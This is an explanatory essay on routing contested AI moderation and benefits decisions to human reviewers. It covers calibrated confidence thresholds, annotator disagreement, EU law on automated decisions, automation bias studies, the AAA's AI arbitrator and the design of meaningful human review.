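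## Finding contested cases and sending them to people

If a model grants the same disability claim in 15 runs out of 20, the agency using it has good reason to send the claim to an official. Escalation means passing a case from the machine to a person or a higher body. Most escalation systems use this kind of signal, so the machine decides cases when its confidence is high and escalates them when it is low. But a model can also be confident about a case on which people disagree, and it will then settle a contested question without anyone noticing.

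### Hard cases and contested cases

A case is hard for a model when the model is likely to get it wrong, for example because a payslip is blurred or a comment uses an unfamiliar Ecuadorian expression. Better evidence, a stronger model or a specialist can help with a hard case, but they will not settle a contested one, even if it is easy to understand.

| | People mostly agree | People are split |
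|---|---|---|
| **Model is confident** | The model can decide | The model settles a contested question unnoticed |
| **Model is unsure** | Try a search, a stronger model or a specialist | Send it to people with authority over the norm |

The top right cell is the dangerous one. A confidence score measures how strongly a model favours one answer, not how many people would accept it. A model trained on majority labels can label a joke toxic with 95% confidence while 40% of readers disagree.

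*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) measured how badly a score can miss such cases. Yadav ran a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text on 142,658 online comments, each with a record of how many raters had called it toxic. For example, the model gave a 96% probability of toxicity to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters had called toxic. When Yadav paired a comment from the most disputed quarter with one from the rest, the model was less confident about the more disputed comment only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

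He got a better signal by asking the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity, and averaging how undecided the answers were. This picked out the disputed comment 75% of the time. On a second dataset, about hate speech, it did so only 52% of the time, probably because the six questions no longer matched what people were disagreeing about. Specialist toxicity classifiers did not need the extra questions because their ordinary confidence already followed human disagreement fairly well. The size of the effect also depends on the mix of comments. On a smaller sample of 435, the cheap model's figures were 56% and 61%.

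A platform also has to decide whether escalation is meant to minimise expected losses or to have people decide contested cases, because these aims can select different comments. Suppose it assigns a loss of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to a human review, and treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is. If raters split evenly, removal has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as a review, so a review doesn't reduce the expected loss. If one rater in six calls the comment toxic, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected loss of 0.83, and a review reduces the expected loss more than it would for any other comment. A platform that minimises expected losses will therefore send its reviewers comments that few people find toxic, and will have no reason to send them the ones that divide people most. Yadav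 acknowledges that an even split may reflect a dispute about values rather than a 50% chance of error. A platform that wants people to decide contested cases has to look for those cases separately.

### Signals of disagreement

Disagreement among several different models can be more informative than a single model's confidence. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 language models and three human coders the same instructions for classifying texts from 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement among the models as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that say yes. This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the studies where the human coders agreed fairly well overall, model disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which the coders were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided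 them. A split of 11 models to 2 gives 0.26, so usually only a few models dissented even on the texts that divided people.

The three coders were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students with similar training, and many of the tasks were dry, such as deciding whether a text concerned fiscal policy. Models that can identify a borderline budget document might still miss a word that people in Quito disagree about.

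Some disagreement also disappears when the instructions improve. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences in how people interpret an item from errors in recording their own view, and vague instructions can add to both. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one study's instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. An organisation that finds a cluster of disputed cases should therefore check its policy's wording before concluding that the dispute is about values.

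Models can also report their own uncertainty. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answering questions about court opinions could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say", and they were less certain on questions where human annotators agreed less. This is more encouraging than Yadav's result, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

Sending every doubtful case to a stronger model would be cheaper than sending it to a person, and can work well when the case is merely hard. But on prose with no reference answer, every judging model tested in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) was confident despite performing close to chance, so a second model's verdict may be just another confident guess.

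### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Someone has to choose the level of confidence above which the machine decides alone, however good the signal is. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for this, called selective evaluation, which gives a statistical guarantee that the machine's decisions will agree with people's at a chosen rate. The paper uses it to compare pairs of AI-written texts, but it suits any decision with two options, such as keeping or removing a post.

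1. **Collect a calibration set.** This is a sample of cases that people have already judged. If several people judged a case, the majority's answer counts as the human one.
2. **Run the model** on each case, recording its decision and its confidence.
3. **Choose a risk limit *α* and an error level *δ*.** With *α* = 10% and *δ* = 10%, the operator wants 90% confidence that the model will disagree with people in at most 10% of the cases it decides.
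4. **Test the strictest threshold first**, for example a confidence of 0.999. Count the calibration cases that reach it (*n*) and the disagreements among them (*k*), and calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
5. **Lower the threshold step by step** while the bound stays within the limit. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
6. **Apply that threshold to new cases.** The model decides those that reach it and passes on the rest.

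The method uses an upper bound because the observed rate *k*/*n* might be low by luck. The bound is the highest true rate at which so few disagreements would still be reasonably likely:

upper bound = the largest *R* for which P(Bin(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ *δ*

Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of disagreements in *n* independent cases if each has probability *R* of producing one. The calculation is exact and needs no bell-curve approximation. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives the same bound as a spreadsheet formula, BETA.INV(1 − *δ*, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

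Suppose a platform has a few hundred calibration cases and wants a 10% risk limit with 90% confidence. The counts are invented, and the bounds are exact to one decimal place.

| Threshold | Cases decided | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 6.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 260 | 21 | 8.1% | 10.7% | Fail |

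The platform would use 0.90. If the 200 cases at that threshold had contained 16 disagreements instead of 12, the bound would have been 11.04% instead of 8.76%, and the threshold would have failed despite an observed rate of 8%. With 200 cases, a threshold can pass with at most 14 disagreements. The test is stricter with a small calibration set, since even a threshold with no disagreements needs at least 22 cases to pass.

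Statisticians call steps 4 and 5 fixed-sequence testing. If the platform instead searched hundreds of thresholds for the one that let the model decide the most cases, each extra test would raise the chance of a false pass. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides *δ* by the number of tests, which can make every test very hard to pass. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure makes this correction unnecessary.

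The 90% applies to the procedure, not to any individual post. If many platforms each drew a fresh calibration set and followed these steps, at least nine in ten would get a threshold that kept true disagreement at or below 10%.

### Simulated annotators

The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, but the model then decides very few cases. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4's own probabilities overstated how often people would agree with it. They therefore showed the model a few judgements by one real annotator and had it predict that person's verdict on the new case. They did this separately for five annotators and averaged the five sets of probabilities.

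Suppose the five simulated annotators give "remove" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20. The average, 0.65, is the model's confidence in removal, which is low enough that the case goes to a person. If the system had used a single prompt that happened to resemble the first annotator, it would have removed the post.

On a set of summaries of Reddit posts, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.196 to 0.039. Imitating real people may explain only part of the improvement, because varying the prompt at all seems to make a model less overconfident. When the researchers gave the examples random verdicts, the gap still fell to 0.079. On a second dataset, random verdicts produced most of the improvement that real ones did.

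Jung and colleagues also arranged three models in a cascade, with the small Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, and divided *δ* among them. Each model handed on its low-confidence cases. The table shows results for the summaries at a target of 90% agreement, over 1,000 random splits of the data. Coverage is the share of cases that the machine decides without escalation.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
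|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold of 0.90, trusting its confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold based on the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Using the upper bound instead of the observed rate lowered coverage by two percentage points and nearly doubled the success rate. These 2024 results used models that are now old, and better ones should be able to decide more cases. But if the people in the calibration set disagree a lot with each other, even a perfect model cannot predict every majority with high confidence.

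### Later versions

Researchers have since extended the method in three directions. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asks each question with the answers in both orders and averages the results, because models often favour whichever answer they read first. It accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgements as simpler baselines at the same risk limit. Its test is also more lenient than Jung and colleagues'. With a 10% limit, the number of disagreements must be at least one below a tenth of the accepted cases, so 200 accepted cases may contain 19 disagreements, compared with 14 under Jung and colleagues' test. But *SCOPE* guarantees the limit only on average across calibration sets, so an operator who draws an unlucky set has less protection. An agency that will calibrate once and then decide thousands of benefit claims should probably prefer the stricter test.

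*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by the same three researchers, adds a web search. When the model's confidence is low, it searches for evidence and judges again, and it abstains only if its confidence is still low. This suits factual questions, such as how people in Quito use "cholo". It would do little for the two moderators there, because they already agree on how the word is used.

The third extension is for decisions with many options. A model choosing among ten penalties has to spread its probability over all of them, so its confidence becomes a poor guide to whether people would agree. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten candidate texts and a target of 81% agreement. Methods with a single threshold met the target in 48% to 79% of runs, when they should have met it in 90%.

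The solution begins with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to produce a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. If the human choice was among the model's top three in 90% of those past cases, a shortlist of three should contain it about 90% of the time in similar new cases. The model then picks from the shortlist if it is confident enough. With a 90% chance at each stage, the overall target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and this version met it in more than 90% of runs.

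### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees concern agreement with a reference answer, and in *Trust or Escalate* that answer is the majority's. In one of its examples, Mistral-7B chose between two summaries without escalating, and its choice matched the majority, but that majority was only 60% of the annotators. If every case split 60 to 40 and the model always sided with the 60%, it would have a perfect score while overriding 40% of the annotators every time. On average, 81.5% of annotators shared the majority view in the cases that the cascade passed on, against 90.2% in the cases that the models decided. The cases passed on therefore tended to be more disputed, but the difference is too small to keep the models from deciding contested cases.

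In the invented panel used earlier to compare voting methods, removing the post would count as correct under the guarantee, even though most of the people the slur targets wanted it kept.

An operator can change what counts as an error, because the bound works for any yes-or-no measure of failure. For example, the operator could count a machine decision as a failure whenever more than a fifth of raters opposed it, or whenever most raters from the targeted group did. The guarantee would then limit how often the machine makes such decisions. Coverage would probably fall a lot, and the second definition would require raters from the targeted group for every calibration case.

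Matching labels is also weak evidence that a model shares people's reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models agreed closely with the human majority on ethical questions but differed from people in the moral grounds behind their answers. Such a model might match the majority on every calibration case but disagree with it on a new case where those grounds lead to different answers.

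The risk limit also applies to the average over all cases the machine decides. If the rate of disagreement is 5% for Spanish posts and 55% for Kichwa posts, and one post in ten is in Kichwa, the overall rate is 10%. Calibrating separately for each language would reveal the difference, but it requires enough human judgements in each language.

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set, which stops being true when slang shifts, an election begins or users learn to evade the system. Jung and colleagues tested a mild shift by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The guarantee held, but at a target of 90% the models decided only 31.8% of cases. Li and colleagues warn that their own bounds may weaken when the topics or prompts change. A new policy is a bigger problem, because the old human judgements were made under different rules.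 An operator can guard against slower changes by sending people a random sample of the cases the machine has decided and repeating the calculation. With a 10% limit, 15 disagreements in a sample of 200 would be a reason to raise the threshold, because the true rate could still be above 10%.

Escalation also requires enough reviewers. At the 55.7% coverage in the summary experiment, a platform with 10,000 cases a week would escalate 4,430. If 20 reviewers each decide 30 cases a day, five days a week, they can handle 3,000, and the backlog grows by 1,430 every week. The platform could hire more reviewers or automate fewer kinds of decision. It could also lower the threshold until the staff can handle the queue, but the risk would then depend on the staffing budget, and the platform should at least recalculate the bound and publish the new limit. A growing queue also makes reviewers hurry, which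 can defeat the purpose of sending them the cases.

### Asking who would disagree

Conformal methods can also compare a model with individual annotators instead of with their majority. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Ghost Annotator* with four datasets of posts rated for hate speech, violence, offensiveness or acceptability. For each annotator and post, they calculated a non-conformity score, which measures how unusual the mismatch between the model and that person is compared with a calibration set. They also counted "ghost predictions", which are labels the model chose that no human had chosen for that post.

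All four models tested tended to be more uncertain when people disagreed more, though the link was weak in some datasets. The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when making ghost predictions, which are decisions that nobody on the human panel would have made. A system that uses confidence to choose which cases to send to people could therefore let some of these predictions through.

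Lai and colleagues then summarised each annotator's scores as a profile of three numbers, did the same for the model's ghost predictions, and looked for the annotators whose profiles were closest to the model's. By chance alone, about a quarter of any group should be among the closest quarter of annotators. When they built the model's profile from the other three datasets, about 21% to 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were in that quarter, compared with 28% to 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The young African men were already the largest group of annotators, so recruiting more of them would not by itself have solved the problem.

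The researchers suspect a bias in the models' shared training text, because the pattern was nearly identical across models. But when they built the profile from the dataset that the annotators had labelled, the pattern varied from model to model. The results may have been nearly identical partly because three numbers can record so little about a model. All four models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial systems might behave differently.

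It is still a good idea to send uncertain or divergent cases to the reviewers whose judgements the model is least likely to reproduce, as Lai and colleagues propose. For "my cholo", that might be an indigenous reviewer from the Andes whose decisions the model often fails to predict, rather than whoever is free next. This method doesn't limit the error rate, so the system would still need a calibrated threshold. It should also select reviewers more by their past decisions than by their demographic group, since members of the same community often disagree about a slur.

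### Meta's plans

These choices will soon affect very many posts. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for content enforcement across its apps over the next few years, to find and remove severe violations such as scams and illegal content more accurately. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board, reports that Meta expects the models to work in 98% of the languages that people speak online. The co-chairs see a chance to reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations.

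On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board asked the public for evidence on how companies should use language models in moderation. Its call for evidence, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), includes questions about how to route content, when to escalate it to human review and how to audit the system. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will draw on it for a report to the whole industry. The Board also warns that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Yadav's model was often confident about these kinds of comment when raters were split.

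A confidence threshold works better for the scams that Meta mentions than for reclaimed slurs. Investigators can usually establish whether an advertisement is a fraud, so doubt about a scam mostly reflects the difficulty of the case rather than disagreement over values. A system that works well on scams could still be overconfident about contested posts. Meta would have to calibrate the two kinds of decision separately, and for slurs it would first have to choose whose agreement to measure.

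## Human review that can change the outcome

Sending a contested case to a person helps only if that person can change the decision and sometimes does. An official who has four minutes to read a finished draft may approve almost everything, which in effect leaves the decision to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency of reviewers to accept a machine's output when they should question it. EU law is meant to guard against it, but the evidence on whether reviewers resist it is mixed.

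### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention.

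Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough, an agency could escape Article 22 by having a clerk approve each decision without reviewing it. Europe's data protection authorities therefore wrote in 2018 guidelines that token involvement does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

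The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed another way to avoid the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a rejected borrower would have little protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, according to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies without anyone having to invoke it.

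If the warehouse worker's benefits agency bought a "fitness for work" score from a contractor, and its officials refused nearly everyone who scored low, the score would probably count as the decision, even though an official signed every letter. It is less clear whether the ruling covers software the agency runs itself, because the Court was worried about work split between two organisations.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objects that this moves away from a general ban, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) has made a similar complaint. The Council was still reworking the text in June, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz,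 2026). The 2016 wording applies until a final version is in force.

Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start in December 2027 for most systems that decide cases. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists systems intended for public authorities separately, with a later date. Under the Act, those already in use have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

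Both laws require that a reviewer be able to override the machine. Neither says how often reviewers must catch its mistakes.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

The technology policy scholar Ben Green thinks this omission undermines the whole approach. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

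An online experiment gives some support to his worry about appearances. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 participants rated decisions attributed to an AI judge as less fair than those attributed to a human judge, but rated decisions attributed to a human and an AI together about the same as a human's. An institution can therefore gain trust by adding a reviewer, even if the reviewer never corrects anything.

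Behavioural experiments have produced more mixed results than Green's conclusion suggests. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and a third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. They may have trusted both too much, so this result does not show that they handled bad advice well.

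Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it matches a stereotype. They found it among the 904 members of the public but not among the civil servants. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm against parents receiving childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made them more careful. If so, civil servants may become less careful as people forget the scandal.

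#### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on real court files. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant never responds, which is common in debt cases. An assistant built on GPT-4.1 checked each file against seven requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued within four years of the last payment. It marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the lines it relied on.

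The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

| Measure | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the last payment and time limit | 78% | 88% |
| Correct on the balance owed | 86% | 95% |
| Inflated requests caught | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
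| Cases with fatal defects caught | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. That is roughly 4.3 minutes per case instead of 5.8 for all seven requirements. The gain on fatal defects is a single case, so it shows little. When students with the assistant objected that a request was inflated, they were wrong about half the time.

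These reviewers corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they were more accurate than the assistant alone. But they also accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Students who had just finished a training session may also have been more attentive than staff who have already reviewed many files.

The quotations probably helped. As Worledge and colleagues note, earlier studies found that fluent explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice, while evidence they can check tends to make them rely on it less. A student who sees the quoted payment date can confirm it in a few seconds.

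#### Trial judges in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with serving judges, which randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law, and the control group received just the general course.

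Districts with more judges in the fully trained group resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of such judges, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly. The training also steered judges towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify.

This is good evidence that courts can work faster with AI, but weak evidence that judges correct it. A falling appeal rate could mean better judgments, or only that losing parties missed mistakes or could not afford to appeal. The judges also used JudgeGPT mostly for research and writing support, which is different from reviewing a finished decision. Neither experiment measured how often a serving judge rejects an AI draft on a contested question.

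### When no later fact shows the reviewer wrong

Automation bias would be harder to measure on a contested question. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue, counts automation bias only when the pathologist's unaided estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the pathologist's assisted estimate was wrong. That test requires a known correct answer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole, uses the rate at which participants agreed with the AI. This measure works without a correct answer, but it also counts people who agreed for good reasons.

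Reviewers of value-laden cases also get little feedback. A pathologist can learn from a later test that she misjudged a sample, but a moderator will never see a result that proves she was wrong to remove or restore a comment containing "my cholo". If the system's draft persuades two moderators to remove such comments, their agreement may look like confirmation that removal is right.

Researchers can still measure how far a draft moves people. *Stuck on Suggestions* does this for anchoring, the pull of a number or an opinion that someone has already seen:

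anchoring = |*A* − *B*| / (|*A* − *M*| + |*A* − *B*|)

*B* is the reviewer's estimate before seeing the machine's, *M* is the machine's estimate, and *A* is the reviewer's estimate afterwards. Suppose an official rates the warehouse worker's unfitness at 70 out of 100, sees that the software rates it at 40, and changes the rating to 50. The official has moved 20 of the 30 points towards the software's rating, so the anchoring score is 20/30, or 0.67. The software's rating may have unduly influenced the official, or the software's draft may have contained a good argument.

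An agency could get a clearer answer by taking a difficult claim it has already closed and giving half of its officials a draft that grants it and the other half a draft that refuses it, both competently argued. If, for example, 80% granted the claim after reading the favourable draft and 45% did so after reading the unfavourable one, the draft would have determined the outcome for at least 35 officials in every 100, because the facts and the law were the same. That would show that the software has a great deal of influence over this question, even if nobody knows the right answer.

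A second AI model may not correct errors from an earlier screening. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from such a screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself.

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has built human review into every case that its AI arbitrator handles. AAA-ICDR trained the software on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. The service, launched in November 2025 for construction disputes, now takes commercial ones too. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure:

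1. **Both parties opt in.** If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. **The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.** The software summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. **The software sets out the case**, with a timeline, each side's position and the key issues. The parties can comment on this for the arbitrator.
4. **A human arbitrator edits the list of issues.**
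5. **The software analyses each issue**, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
6. **The software drafts an award.** The arbitrator revises it, signs it and issues it.

Checking the issues before the analysis is sensible because a missing issue would distort everything that follows. The parties are also well placed to catch factual mistakes about their own dispute. But they never see the analysis or the draft award. A contractor can correct the date a roof began to leak, but cannot respond to the software's conclusion that nine months was an unreasonable time to repair it. Only the arbitrator can catch a mistake in that conclusion. Parties do not usually see a draft written by a human arbitrator either, but that arbitrator has had to work out the reasons for it.

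The American Arbitration Association has described the human arbitrator's role in different ways. Its June 2026 statement, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, calls the role central and says the arbitrator remains responsible for the award. But its chief technology officer, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, said the concept was "to let the AI lead" while a person reviews and validates its output. The law firm Gowling WLG has asked how much discretion the arbitrator really has over the draft. Figures on how often arbitrators change the result would help answer that.

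The system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association claims savings of 20–25% in time and 35–45% in cost. It has also projected that a case that usually takes 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45, as Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports. That would be a time saving of 40–50%, which does not match the 20–25% claim. Akin Gump reported both time figures in February, before the first award, so neither can have come from completed live cases.

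Akin Gump also warns that a losing party might resist enforcement abroad by arguing that no arbitrator really made the award. After the Quebec annulment, an arbitrator would be wise to record what they changed and why. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) leaves cross-border elements and "cultural nuances" to later phases.

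### Designing the review

#### Deciding before seeing the draft

The simplest protection against anchoring is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice from a supposed AI made participants less accurate, especially when they saw it before making their own judgement.

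In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to make 199 participants think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide before seeing it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants tended to like them less. Deciding first also uses up much of the time automation saves, because the reviewer has to read the whole file.

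An agency can avoid part of this drawback by hiding only the software's answer to the open value question. The official reviewing the warehouse worker's case would see her earnings, the medical records and the software's summary of where they conflict. Before opening the draft, the official would record how much pain should count as too much. The AAA could similarly ask its arbitrators for a provisional view between steps 4 and 5.

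#### Showing both sides

Another option is to give the reviewer the best case for each outcome instead of a single recommendation. Julian Michael and colleagues compared these formats in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges answered questions about a passage they could not read, with help from advisers who could. They answered correctly 84% of the time when two advisers argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases.

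Those questions had right answers. On a contested question, two-sided arguments cannot make a reviewer more accurate in the same sense, but they do remove the default. An official who reads arguments for granting the claim and for refusing it has to choose between them, rather than just sign a single draft. The reviewer has more to read, though, and weak arguments can make a clear case look contested. If the software also writes one side better than the other, it again favours one outcome, in a way that is harder to notice.

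#### Panels from the cultures affected

A panel of three Ecuadorians would be more likely than a reviewer in California to notice that a draft had misread "my cholo", but how much the panel helps depends on its voting rule.

Suppose each member of a three-person panel independently catches 60% of the machine's misreadings and wrongly objects to 5% of its sound decisions. If two members must object to reopen a case, the panel catches 65% of the misreadings, barely more than one person would. If one objection is enough, the panel catches 94% but also reopens 14% of the sound decisions. The second rule seems better when the mistakes concern local meaning, because one person who knows the expression can explain it to the others. In a dispute over values, a single objection should reopen the discussion but probably not decide the outcome.

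The calculation assumes that the three reviewers judge independently, which they don't if they all read the same persuasive draft first. People from one city may also share blind spots. Most of the evidence for such panels comes from studies of people labelling posts from scratch, so an operator should test whether a panel also corrects a machine's mistakes when it can see the machine's answer. Three reviewers cost at least three times as much as one, which limits panels to cases that are important or will guide many others.

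#### Time per case

The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 debt requests a year that need manual review. Its staff spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages. That adds up to as much as 2,000 hours a year. The research assistants who prepared the answers for the experiment averaged 14.1 minutes per request, and at that pace the court would need up to 7,050 hours.

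An agency that introduces AI to save time will be tempted to shorten the human review until it does. Before setting a quota, the agency could measure how many mistakes reviewers catch in four, eight and twelve minutes. Some mistakes, such as a wrong date, will be quick to find. Weighing a person's pain against a legal standard probably takes longer, and an average across all cases hides the difference.

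#### Override rates

The override rate is the share of machine outputs that reviewers change. It is cheap to track but easy to misread. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

errors that remain = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

| Situation (invented) | *e* | *c* | *f* | Override rate | Errors that remain |
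|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, careful reviewers | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Poor machine, passive reviewers | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| Poor machine, careful reviewers | 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Good machine, distrustful reviewers | 5% | 100% | 26% | 30% | 25% |

The same override rate can therefore come from a system that works or one that fails. In Poland, officials could change the category that software assigned to an unemployed person, which determined the help available. They did so in fewer than one case in 100, partly because they lacked time and feared their supervisors, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. People can be just as passive when no software is involved. Worledge and colleagues audited a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment in the Los Angeles court. Six had defects that should have prevented judgment, but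 the court rejected none of the 92 on the requirements audited.

A high rate of overturned decisions may mean that the machine is bad, that reviewers distrust it, that only its most doubtful cases reach them, or that there is a disagreement about values. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia judges who received risk scores for sentencing. The judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, even though the scores rated them as likely to reoffend. This leniency was in keeping with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so more accurate predictions would not have changed the judges' minds.

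To tell these situations apart, an organisation can add drafts with known mistakes to the queue, much as airports project images of weapons onto baggage scanner screens. It can also have a second person decide a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts. For value-laden cases, the planted mistake has to be a clear departure from the policy, such as ignoring the exception for reclaimed slurs. Reviewers should record why they overrode a draft, but if only overrides require an explanation, busy reviewers have a reason to agree. Asking for a one-sentence explanation on a random sample of approvals would reduce that incentive.

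## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and revising the norms

A reviewer's one-sentence note can help an organisation check its own work, but the person who lost the case needs more. If she accepts the facts, she can only argue with the choices that the decider made, so she has to know what they were. In a contested case, a usable statement of reasons gives the facts and then:

- the norm that the decider applied
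- the reading of that norm, if the words allow more than one
- the values in conflict, and which of them counted for more
- the strongest view on the other side
- what would have changed the result.

Suppose that the platform has adopted the policy it worked out in Quito, which allows affectionate slurs between friends. Someone reports the comment "my cholo", the platform leaves it up, and the person who reported it wants to know why. An invented statement could read:

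> You asked us to remove a comment in which a user in Ecuador calls a friend "my cholo". We have left it up because the friend replied warmly and the two often write to each other. Our policy bans slurs that demean people but allows affectionate use between friends. We read "between friends" to include conversations that strangers can see, though a narrower reading would cover only private messages. We gave more weight to the freedom of people who have reclaimed this word than to the distress of readers who know it as an insult. The best argument against our decision is that those readers cannot tell that the two are friends, and that people who mean harm can misuse the exception. We would have removed the comment if the friend had objected, or if the writer had used the word about somebody else. Software drafted this decision and a reviewer approved it. You can appeal to a reviewer who has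 not seen the case.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an online platform that restricts a user's post to state the facts and the legal or contractual ground it relied on, whether it used software, and how the user can appeal. The platform doesn't have to describe the opposing view or what would have changed the result.

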